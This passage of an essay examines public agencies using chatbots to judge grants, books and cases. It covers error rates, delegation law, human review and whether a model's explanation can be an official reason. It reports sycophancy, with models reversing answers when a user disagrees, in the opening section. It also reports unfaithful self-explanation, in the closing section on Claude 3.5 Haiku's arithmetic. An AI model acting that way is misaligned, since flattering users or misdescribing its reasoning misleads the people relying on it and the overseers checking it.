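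Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two allowances for reasoning, changed its answer in 11 per cent of trials with the fresh prompt and in 55 per cent when the argument came as a reply. The difference came from the conversation, which showed that the user disagreed. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers in no more than 19 per cent of trials in either version, and GPT-5.1 did so less often when its own earlier answer was in view.

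These results make McMahon's suspicion plausible but don't confirm it. ChatGPT could infer Fox's wishes only from the text it had. If he started a new conversation for each description, it had only a single prompt. If he worked through the list in one long conversation, it also had his earlier requests and its own earlier answers. Running a sample of the descriptions both ways would show how much this matters, at least for the model tested.

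### What a better model fixes

Newer models have removed some of these errors. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) wanted GPT-4o to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, but the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, or 229,000 tokens, and the model could accept only 128,000 tokens. They had to give it summaries instead, which may have left out details that mattered. Several current models accept around a million tokens, so a school district can now put a whole book into the prompt, and a department can put in a whole contract. The leading models are also much less sensitive to the order of arguments than the small ones, though an 11 per cent reversal rate on hard cases is still high for decisions about somebody's rights.

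Other errors will remain however much models improve. A model can't judge a text that nobody has given it and that it never saw in training. It also can't work out which of several meanings an agency intended if the agency never decided. Following instructions more closely may even worsen the results of a slanted prompt, because a more capable model told to look for any connection at all will find some that a weaker model would miss.

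### How most flags can be wrong

Even with a clear criterion and a good model, most of the flagged items can be mistakes. Suppose an agency has 2,000 items, of which 100 meet the criterion. The model correctly flags 95 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 1,900, which is 190 items. Only 95 of the 285 flagged items meet the criterion, so the precision is one third.

The same model has given the correct answer on 1,805 of the 2,000 items, or about 90 per cent. An official who hears "90 per cent accurate" will probably suppose that nine flags in ten are right. The general formula is

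precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, meaning the share of all items that meet the criterion, s is the share of those that the model catches, and f is the share of the remaining items that it wrongly flags. With s fixed at 95 per cent, precision depends on the other two like this:

| Items that meet the criterion | Model wrongly flags 10% of the rest | 5% of the rest | 1% of the rest |
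|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 16% | 49% |

A better model moves the agency to the right in this table, which helps a lot. But when only one item in a hundred meets the criterion, even a model that wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the rest will be wrong in about half of its flags.

Fox's review was in the worst part of the table. NEH staff had already marked the 1,162 grants as having no connection with DEI, so few real cases should have remained if the term had an agreed meaning. If the staff had missed 2 per cent, or 23 grants, and ChatGPT had performed like the model in the example, it would have flagged about 136 grants, 22 of them correctly, a precision of 16 per cent. By contrast, Mason City's list consisted of books that had already been challenged, so its base rate was probably high.

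### A check an agency could run

An agency doesn't need to guess at its error rate. It can draw 200 flagged items at random, have somebody read the actual works, and count the mistakes. If 30 of the 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 15 per cent. Another random 200 would have given a slightly different figure, and the usual formula shows how different it might be:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

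The agency can then report an error rate of 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 20 per cent. At half an hour per item, the reading takes 100 hours. That is manageable for a list of thousands, and a body with a list as short as Mason City's 19 books can read everything on it. The agency should decide beforehand what error rate it would accept. If it cancelled 1,400 grants with an error rate of 15 per cent, it would cancel about 210 by mistake.

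The agency should also sample the unflagged items, and mix them with the flagged ones so that the person checking them can't tell which is which. In the example above, the model missed 5 of the 1,715 items it didn't flag, and a random sample of 200 of those will more often than not contain none of the five. As a rule of thumb, finding zero mistakes in a sample of n is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 1.5 per cent, or about 26 items. An agency screening for something dangerous would need a larger sample.

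Koomullil improves on plain random sampling by grouping the texts according to how three models voted and sampling more heavily from those with the most money attached. In that collection, the word "Education" covers 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, so one wrong label there would matter more than thousands of others. Eight ways of using the machine labels gave estimates of total research funding from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion, but after correction with the human sample, the estimates were within $0.4 billion of each other. An agency that only wants a total can therefore use quite a biased model, though the correction doesn't help a person whose own grant has the wrong label.

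The interval of 10 to 20 per cent also accounts only for chance in which items were sampled, not for mistakes by the person who read them. In Koomullil's study, changing which of the three people's answers were treated as correct moved the estimated total by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. An agency should therefore have at least two people read the sample separately, and should report how often they disagreed.

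### How well do people do?

A defender of these tools can fairly reply that human reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. In Koomullil's study, all three readers agreed on whether a grant was for research for 77 per cent of the descriptions. On labelling 150 of them again some weeks later, the first reader chose the same one of the three labels for only 75 per cent. By comparison, the three language models' disagreement on 20 per cent of the whole collection isn't alarming.

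Some direct comparisons favour the models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 political science studies. They labelled 100 texts for each classification by hand and gave 13 models the same written instructions. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the same texts that divided the researchers, and clearer instructions improved agreement in both groups. Much of what looks like model error may therefore come from faulty instructions.

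Two other studies found similar results. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted software research papers into 22 types of problem and agreed on 65.9 per cent of the papers, while the model's agreement with the two people ranged from 67.0 to 81.8 per cent. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people looked for research methods in 911 abstracts and agreed 79.1 per cent of the time. Against the labels they agreed on, the model's precision was 90.5 per cent, and it found 99.1 per cent of the methods.

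Agreement with people is an imperfect test, though, because people can agree on a mistake, so Liu and colleagues added another. Their models did badly on agreement. The sets of codes that two people gave the same message overlapped by 0.52 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a person's and a model's overlapped by only 0.30. But when an education researcher compared the sets without knowing who had produced them, the researcher preferred the human version in 51.5 per cent of comparisons and the model's in 48.5 per cent, a difference well within chance. This was one expert's opinion, but it suggests that a low rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that a model is worse.

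Professional judges have failings that a model may lack. Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided the same war crimes appeal. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether an earlier decision supported the conviction, and only the earlier decision should have mattered. The judges responded to sympathy and largely disregarded the earlier decision, while GPT-4o followed the earlier decision and largely disregarded sympathy. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier decision supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge, because legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a judge should apply rules that strictly.

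A fair test would therefore compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the work, using the same items, material and definition. No public body in these cases is known to have made this comparison. The model could easily do better, particularly if the alternative is an official working in a hurry. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 paid online workers, who agreed with the researchers much less than the models did.

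But the models did well in these studies under conditions that Mason City and the NEH didn't provide. The researchers defined each label, supplied the text to be judged and compared the results with human labels. The good scores support using that method, but not asking a bare question about a title.

Language models also tend to make mistakes on the same texts. When Koomullil compared three models with the final human labels, all three were wrong together on 3.8 per cent of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. People share blind spots too. Liu and colleagues found codes on which the human coders agreed with each other but the expert sided with the models. Still, twenty reviewers with separate piles of applications will misread different things, and a colleague may notice. When an agency runs one prompt over every application, a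 misreading of a common word affects every project that uses it.

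## Who made the decision

When an agency runs one prompt over a thousand applications, it is hard to say who decided any of them. It helps to separate who had the legal power to decide, who weighed the material and reached a conclusion, and who has to answer for the result. In a well-run office, one official usually fills all three roles, alone or with their staff, but in the recorded cases this was often not so.

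| Case | Who held the power | Who exercised judgment | Who answered for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | The chairperson | Fox and Cavanaugh chose the test; ChatGPT applied it to 1,162 descriptions | The government, in court |
| Mason City books | The school district | ChatGPT at first, then staff checking the 19 titles | The district, mostly through Exman's interviews |
| Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters | The safety group | The group, on police advice that included Copilot's false match | The chief constable, before Parliament |

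A language model appears only in the middle column. Nobody has given a model legal power in these cases, and nobody can discipline it, sue it or vote it out. The dispute is about the legal consequences when an official who has that power leaves the judgment to a model.

### The argument from delegation

A critic can argue that such a decision is unlawful whether or not the model's answer was right:

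1. The law gives the decision to a particular official or body.
2. That official may not pass the judgment on without legal authority.
3. An official who adopts a model's answer without reading the material has passed the judgment on.

The usual reply is that a model is a tool. Ascher takes this to be the main lesson of the NEH ruling, and calls it a category error to treat a model as a source of authority or expertise. An official who works out a pension on a calculator has not delegated the decision to it, and a minister who follows a junior's memo has still made the decision.

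The tool reply doesn't affect the claim that the law gives the decision to somebody in particular, but that claim is weaker in some cases. Congress gave the NEH's decision to its chairperson. Iowa put its duty on school districts, so an assistant superintendent could carry it out. Where a statute names a department, many people inside it may lawfully decide.

The reply works better against the claim that the official delegated the judgment, because a delegate must be able to hold an office or accept a power, and ChatGPT can't do either. But the critic can still object that the official who had the power didn't use it, wherever the answer came from. If a minister decided by tossing a coin, the decision would be unlawful even though the minister had delegated nothing to the coin.

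The remaining claim is that adopting an answer without reading it amounts to giving up the judgment. A calculator is a poor comparison, because an official who uses one has made every judgment before pressing a key. Fox's prompt left ChatGPT to determine what DEI meant, how remote a connection counted and what each project was about.

Busy officials sign juniors' memos they have barely read, and courts tolerate a good deal of this, which makes it harder to object when an official signs off on a model's answer. But with a memo, somebody in the department has read the file. That person holds a post, has duties and can explain the recommendation. If an official signs off on a model's answer and no one has read the material, nobody with legal authority has exercised judgment at any stage.

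The critic's argument is therefore convincing when the criterion is open to interpretation and no authorised person has looked at the work. It is much weaker when an official has defined the criterion precisely, supplied the full text and tested a sample of the answers. That official made the important judgments while designing the process, and the model's role is closer to a calculator's.

### American law: who can say no, and who must hear

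American courts usually let the head of an agency pass work to subordinates, even if the statute doesn't mention it. They are stricter about outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency needs evidence of Congress's permission before it hands a decision to an outside body. An agency may still take an outsider's advice.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise services, and a private company calculates the projections that determine how much they pay. The US Supreme Court recently upheld this arrangement by six votes to three because the FCC kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The company submits its figures to the FCC for approval, as the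 Court describes, but under the FCC's rules the figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

This ruling helps an agency that uses a chatbot. If the power to reject the model's answers is enough, an official who had that power still counts as the decision-maker, even if they never used it. But the company mostly did arithmetic using a formula the FCC had set, so the ruling may not extend to a judgment about what a book depicts.

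An older line of cases is more demanding. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agents at stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. Agents challenged his order in fifty suits, alleging that he had signed it without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the US Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear," and the Court held that such an order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary had not.

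The Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony, and the Court allowed "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it. But the same people had to weigh the evidence and make the decision. If the Secretary could lawfully delegate the whole task to an assistant, which the Court left open, the assistant would have to make the order as well as hold the hearing.

*Morgan* also rested on a statute that required a full hearing. No such statute covered Mason City's books or the cancellation of NEH grants. The rule fits Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals far better. A referee who read only a model's draft without attending the hearing probably would not satisfy it, but one who heard the witnesses and then edited the draft probably would, because *Morgan* doesn't require officials to write their own first drafts.

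The same dispute came before the US Supreme Court repeatedly. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down the order because the stockyard agents had not received the full hearing the statute required. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), it disapproved of questioning the Secretary about how he had reached his conclusions, including how closely he had studied the record and how he had consulted his subordinates.

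That last ruling makes the 1936 rule hard to enforce. An official must consider the evidence, but an objector normally can't ask whether they did. Courts make exceptions, for example where there is strong evidence of bad faith. Chatbots may change this somewhat, because a prompt and its answer are documents. An objector could use a log of 1,000 answers copied into a spreadsheet in an afternoon to show how much reading took place, without asking what the official was thinking.

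### British law: the minister's other self

British ministers could not personally take the thousands of decisions that Parliament assigns to them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that the civil servant's decision was the minister's own. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that this is not delegation, because the official acts as the minister's "alter ego".

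In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales (2025) warned that nobody can assume the principle that treats officials as the minister's other self also covers an automated system. Nor, he said, can anyone assume that a power to delegate to a person allows delegation to such a system. He thought this mattered less where a person actively decides with AI as an aid.

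The reasoning in *Carltona* supports his doubt. Lord Greene said in his judgment that a minister who left an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament. The principle assumes that ministers choose officials for their competence and that departments can hold them to account. A minister can also answer for choosing a bad model, but the model has no rank, training or duty of its own to justify treating its answer as the minister's.

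The law also bars even trusted officials from taking some decisions. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had considered the detention order when the law required the Secretary of State to do it personally. A language model's answer could hardly have met that requirement either.

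The closest case to the present problem is *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), in which a county council had allowed cinemas to show only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court held the condition unlawful because it put the council's power "into the hands of a third person or body". In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court accepted a similar condition under which the council could still permit a film that the board had refused. The council could rely on someone else's judgment of a film's content as long as it kept a real power to disagree.

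A separate British rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance. The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), concerned a ministry that refused grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry had been willing to listen to arguments for an exception.

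Sales worries that automated systems apply rigid criteria uniformly. That describes older software better than a chatbot, whose answers can change when a question is rephrased. But if every "Yes" leads to cancellation and nobody will hear an argument against it, the official has still fettered their discretion, however erratic the chatbot's answers are. The rule against fettering applies only where officials have discretion. Iowa's law gave schools none over a book that describes a sex act, so an English court applying this rule to Mason City would have found little to object to.

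Sales also pointed out that consistency has value, and that courts increasingly expect officials to follow their published policies. A well-tested model might help with that. He suggested that where the law grants discretion, the fettering rule could confine AI to raising "red flags" for a person to examine. These points come from a judge's lecture, not a ruling, and the law is still unsettled. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has started a project on whether public bodies need new legislation for automated decisions. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports the Commission's view that no specific legal framework exists.

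### Australia: does a decision need a mind?

An Australian case raised the possibility that nobody had made a decision at all. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$821,762.75 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, and had asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including the estimated interest. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* reports that an officer had produced the letter from a bulk template and could not customise the text or the interest calculation. *'It is a bad look'*, an article in a tax journal, records that the letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name printed at the bottom. The office later insisted that he still owed interest.

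In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). The letter was an outward sign, but no officer had yet considered whether to waive the interest, so the office could still decide that later.

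Justice Kerr dissented. He reasoned that automated systems were weakening the old expectation that a decision involves a human mental process, and that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a clear letter by pointing to what its officers had or hadn't been thinking. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. The Tax Institute (2018) complained that the legal niceties were practically no help in running a modern tax system.

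The majority's test produces odd results for the people affected. Someone whose grant is cancelled without any human considering it can argue that there was no decision and the grant continues, but someone who gets an approval in the same way can lose it. Without a "decision", a court may also have nothing to review, since the main Australian statute on judicial review applies to decisions. *Deliberation and automation*, a critique of the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of the word.

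*Pintarich* would not have helped many people in the chatbot cases anyway. Fox concluded that a grant marked "Yes" should be cancelled, and Exman concluded that a flagged book should leave the shelves. Their reasoning was thin, but the majority's test requires a person to reach a conclusion, whether or not they have good grounds for it. A process fails the test only if it goes from prompt to letter without a person reaching a conclusion.

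### Colombia: a judge who consulted ChatGPT

Courts have stronger reasons than most public bodies to insist that a person decide. In early 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla García, used ChatGPT in a case about whether a health insurer could charge for an autistic boy's treatment. He asked it the legal questions he had to answer himself: whether an autistic minor is exempt from paying for therapies, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases, as TweakTown's *Judge uses ChatGPT in Colombian court case* recounts.

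In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional examined the judge's use of ChatGPT. Herrera (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System*, identifies the concerns as judicial independence, impartiality and due process. The court found no breach of due process, because ChatGPT had not replaced the judge. It accepted that he had used the chatbot after working out his decision and the grounds for it.

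It makes sense to ask whether the official had already decided, because a judge with a settled view can treat ChatGPT's answer as a check, while one without a view may simply adopt it. But this is hard to verify, and Padilla had written that the arguments for his decision "will be determined in line with the use of artificial intelligence", which sounds more as if he meant to rely on the answers. The finding also left open what a judge should do when the chatbot disagrees.

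The Constitutional Court ordered the council that administers the courts to circulate the ruling to every judge's office, and the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) issued a plain-language guide to it. The guidelines that followed, as summarised by the Blavatnik School of Government, bar AI from replacing human reasoning and require judges to verify what it produces, disclose that they used it and keep a detailed record. The record would let a later court check the order of events without relying on the judge's memory.

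### DOGE had no power over the grants

The NEH ruling also depended partly on who had really made the decision. The government argued that McDonald, the acting chairman, had. He testified that he "was the final decider", and the notices went out under his name.

The documents contradicted him. Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT wrote many of the rationales on the list, and he testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component. He added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision." Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the notices, typed in McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the NEH.

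The pressure on McDonald was partly invented. The day before, Fox had told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure, and called the message a time pressure tactic. Christopher Thornton, who directed the NEH's research programmes, also wrote that the cancellation of fellowships "was not an agency decision".

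McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's name was "a fig leaf". She found no source for DOGE's power to make them. Congress had given authority over grants to the chairperson. The executive orders directed DOGE's teams to advise the heads of agencies, and a president can't use an order to create a power that Congress withheld. The government had also weakened its own case by telling the Supreme Court, in a dispute over public records, that DOGE was "purely advisory" and "not created by Congress". The cancellations were therefore *ultra vires*.

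This holding depended on emails and testimony. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained them, McMahon thought this claim was unlikely to succeed. An outsider who sees only a letter with the right official's name at the bottom usually cannot tell that somebody else made the decision.

It may also be vulnerable on appeal. The Supreme Court allows this kind of claim only in narrow circumstances, normally where an agency has violated "a specific prohibition" in a statute. McMahon relied instead on a complete lack of authority, which she considered more basic. That is persuasive, since Congress would hardly think to prohibit an office that didn't exist from doing something. The government can also argue that a judge deciding without a trial shouldn't have disbelieved McDonald's testimony. McMahon answered that the record contradicted the testimony too clearly to leave a genuine dispute.

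The holding about DOGE did not depend on its use of ChatGPT, because DOGE had no power to cancel a grant by any method. That holding would not have covered McDonald if he had typed the prompts and made the final choice himself. His decision could still have failed for other reasons, because McMahon read the statute as tying action against existing grants to findings about individual grantees, not to a new administration's disagreement with the work.

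### "The Government's chosen instrument"

McMahon discussed ChatGPT's role in a different part of the ruling, on free speech. The government had suggested that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. She compared this argument to comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, defined the criterion and adopted the answers.

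Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. This is strong evidence that he did not judge the answers himself, because almost any reader would have rejected some of the rationales, such as the one for the Roman laws.

The district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on the old principle that a public body is responsible for what it does with its tools. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated* (2026), a law firm's commentary, nevertheless calls it an important precedent.

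The passage doesn't undercut the delegation argument, even though it treats ChatGPT as an instrument and nobody delegates to an instrument. McMahon was explaining why the government must answer for ChatGPT's classifications, however little thought its staff gave them. Whether an authorised person exercised judgment is a separate question, which she didn't have to decide because neither Fox nor Cavanaugh was authorised.

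### What makes human review meaningful

In practice, most of these doctrines require an authorised person to genuinely review the model's answer. Sales would ask whether the reviewer's oversight was more than token, whether they had the authority and competence to change the result, and whether they considered all the relevant data. For content judgments, this means meeting four conditions.

| Condition | What to ask | A recorded failure |
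|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | Did they see the work, or only a summary and the model's answer? | Fox and Cavanaugh never opened a grant application |
| What they know | Do they know the subject, and that a model produced the answer? | Nobody told McDonald about ChatGPT |
| How long they have | Is there time to read before the deadline? | One VA employee had a few hours to defend a contract in an earlier DOGE review |
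| What they may overturn | Can they say no, as easily as they can say yes? | DOGE overruled McDonald; HUD staff had to write several sentences to keep a rule |

All four conditions are necessary. McDonald met part of the second because he recognised bad rationales, but he couldn't act on what he knew. Fox could have rejected any answer, but he had no background in the humanities and had read only a few lines about each project.

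Time is the easiest thing to check. One person would have needed 97 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 1,162 descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT. Five minutes is barely enough to read a grant's summary and skim its application. Fox finished the combined list within four days of receiving the staff ratings. An agency that claims to have reviewed every answer should be able to show that its staff had enough time to do so.

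How often reviewers reverse the model also helps show whether they are checking its work. If a model flags 400 items, 5 per cent of them wrongly, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, they will reverse about ten flags. If they reverse none, either the model is much more accurate than that or the reviewers aren't checking the flags properly. A high reversal rate doesn't prove that reviewers read carefully, since they may also overturn correct answers, but an agency that doesn't record reversals can't show that its review achieved anything.

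### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

People with the time and authority to reject a machine's wrong answer may still accept it without checking it enough. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The evidence for it among public officials is mixed.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the largest of which was conducted with civil servants. Everyone received a prediction along with warning signs from other sources that it might be wrong. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. If people trust machines too much, the first group should have followed the advice more often, but none of the experiments found that they did.

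In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm while pursuing parents over childcare benefits.

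These results show only that officials defer to a machine about as much as to an expert, not that they check algorithms well. They also come from numerical predictions, whereas a chatbot gives a fluent reason with its answer, which could make a mistake more persuasive or easier to spot.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each received six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, and they could ignore the advice and consult other sources. Those who received only sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received some bad advice. After statistical adjustment, the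 gap was 14 percentage points.

The trial was small and tested doctors, not grant officers. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so good advice helping the doctors may explain part of the gap. But bad advice still affected the judgments of trained people who had complete cases in their own field, and officials working from a spreadsheet of one-line summaries would probably do worse.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

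Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. The requirement then makes a faulty tool look acceptable without fixing it, and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the employee who approved the result.

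HUD's process for regulations illustrates his concern. HUD promised staff full control in its slides, but its instructions made deletion the default and put most of the work on anyone who disagreed. HUD could then tell critics of the tool that people make every decision, and critics of a particular deletion that a named employee had agreed to it.

Green's argument is too strong if it means that review never corrects anything. Staff in Mason City opened six books and put three back. About two-thirds of the contracts that the VA's tool flagged were still in force by early June 2025, though nobody has shown how much of that was due to careful review. In both cases, people who knew the material could consider more than the model's answer.

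Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the task at all, produce evidence that the proposed human review works, and submit both to public scrutiny. For a content judgment, that evidence needn't be expensive. An agency could mix 50 items that the tool is known to have judged wrongly into the reviewers' pile, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons, and publish how many the reviewers caught.

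## Whether the model's explanation can be the official reason

An official who accepts a model's answer usually gets a short explanation with it, and may be tempted to file that explanation as the official reason. Fox did so when he pasted ChatGPT's sentences into a column headed "DEI Rationale". Whether such an explanation can serve as the official reason depends on why the law requires reasons.

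### What counts as a reason

Suppose a councillor refuses to let a bar open late. The neighbours have complained about noise for years, which would justify the refusal. But the councillor never saw the complaints and refuses out of dislike for the owner. Philosophers call the noise a justifying reason and the dislike a motivating reason. In a sound decision the two are the same, so the councillor would refuse because of the noise.

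A sentence can also sound like a reason without justifying the model's answer or describing what produced it. One NEH grant was for digitising old flap books from a medical library at the University of Minnesota so that they would stay interactive on screen. According to McMahon, ChatGPT connected the project with DEI because it was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". But including more kinds of book in a digital collection has little to do with including people, and McDonald testified that the sentence "mischaracterizes the grant". The sentence also may not describe what produced the answer inside the model, and nobody can tell from reading it whether it does.

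The law uses both the reasons that justify a decision and the reasons that motivated it. The person affected can dispute a justifying reason, and a judge can test it. But if courts ignored motives completely, an agency could act for a bad reason as long as it published a good one.

### Three American rules

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned an order by the US financial regulator that stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was being reorganised. The regulator based the order on old court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support it. The regulator's lawyers then defended the order on the basis of the regulator's expertise. The Court refused to consider that argument because the regulator hadn't relied on it when it made the order. Under *Chenery*, courts judge an agency's decision only on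 the grounds the agency gave at the time, and don't accept a later justification, known as a *post hoc* rationalization. The regulator made the same order again on the new grounds and the Court upheld it in 1947, so an agency that loses under *Chenery* can often start again.

*State Farm* (1983) concerns how good an agency's reasons must be. The federal car safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because drivers could easily detach the belts that manufacturers planned to install. It had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Judges must accept a reasonable explanation even if they disagree with it.

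In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a government official's explanation as contrived. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. But the Court also accepted that officials have political preferences, and that an unstated motive doesn't invalidate a genuine reason.

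### England and the European Union

English law has no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one and judges add one where fairness requires it. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), the House of Lords held that reasons can be brief but must show the reader how the official resolved the main points in dispute. The English counterpart to *Chenery* is *Ermakov* (1996). A council had refused to house a homeless family and then defended the refusal in court on a different ground. The Court of Appeal held that officials may clarify their reasons later but normally may not replace them.

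EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions under the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, normally at the time of the decision. The EU courts treat missing reasons and bad reasons as separate faults. A vague sentence that would fit any applicant may fail for the lack of a real statement of reasons, while a specific but false one fails on its merits. (EU data law adds its own right to an explanation of some automated decisions.)

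UK and EU courts can also strike down a decision taken for an improper purpose. They would therefore apply much the same tests to a pasted chatbot explanation as US courts would.

### Unread, checked or made to order

How a model's explanation fares under the American rules depends mostly on what the official does with it.

| Use of the explanation | *Chenery* | *State Farm* | *Department of Commerce* |
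|---|---|---|---|
| The official adopts it unread | Passes if the agency gives it with the decision | Fails, at least once the court learns that nobody examined the case | Fails if the agency presents it as its own analysis |
| The official checks it and agrees | Passes | Passes if the check covered the evidence and the main objections | Passes |
| The official decides first and asks for grounds | Passes if the grounds go out with the decision, fails if they come later | May pass on paper | Fails if the grounds played no part |

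If the NEH had sent each grantee the explanation from Fox's spreadsheet, a court applying *Chenery* would have judged the agency's decision on that text alone. Under *State Farm*, the court would have rejected the explanation for the Roman laws project, because it doesn't connect the project with DEI. A more sensible explanation might pass if the judge saw nothing else, but an official who hasn't looked at the project still hasn't examined the relevant data.

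When nobody reads the explanation, the actual reason for the decision is that ChatGPT answered "Yes". An agency that wrote this in its letter would satisfy *Department of Commerce*, because the stated reason would be true. It would lose under *State Farm*, because ChatGPT's "Yes" is not a fact about the project. If the agency instead presented ChatGPT's explanation as its own analysis, the decision would look better justified, but the stated reason would be false.

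If the official reads the application, compares the explanation with it and agrees, the explanation expresses the official's own reason. It then doesn't matter who wrote it, just as it doesn't matter when an official adopts a junior's memo. But the official has to check more than whether the explanation is true. ChatGPT's summary of the plastics history is true, but the official still has to ask whether it supports the decision and whether it leaves out anything that points the other way, which at 120 characters it almost certainly does.

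An official who has already decided may still use a model innocently, for example to explain in clear English that a permit was refused because the building is unsafe. The problem arises when the official asks the model for grounds to refuse. Ross's staff spent months finding a department to ask for the census question, whereas a chatbot can supply a presentable ground for almost any decision in seconds. This makes contrived reasons easier to produce, and harder to detect if nobody keeps a record of the request.

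In Fox's review, ChatGPT's answer on each grant came before the decision. But Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant "may relate to DEI", so he was looking for grounds to cancel from the beginning. DOGE went on to cancel most of the grants for which neither ChatGPT nor the staff had found such grounds.

### Does the explanation report what produced the answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Such an explanation can still be a terrible justification ("I said yes because the word 'inclusive' appears"), and a model can also give an excellent justification that does not describe how it reached its answer.

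An explanation that follows a "Yes" or "No" can't have caused that verdict. It could still describe what did, but nothing in the process ensures this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the textbook method of carrying the one.

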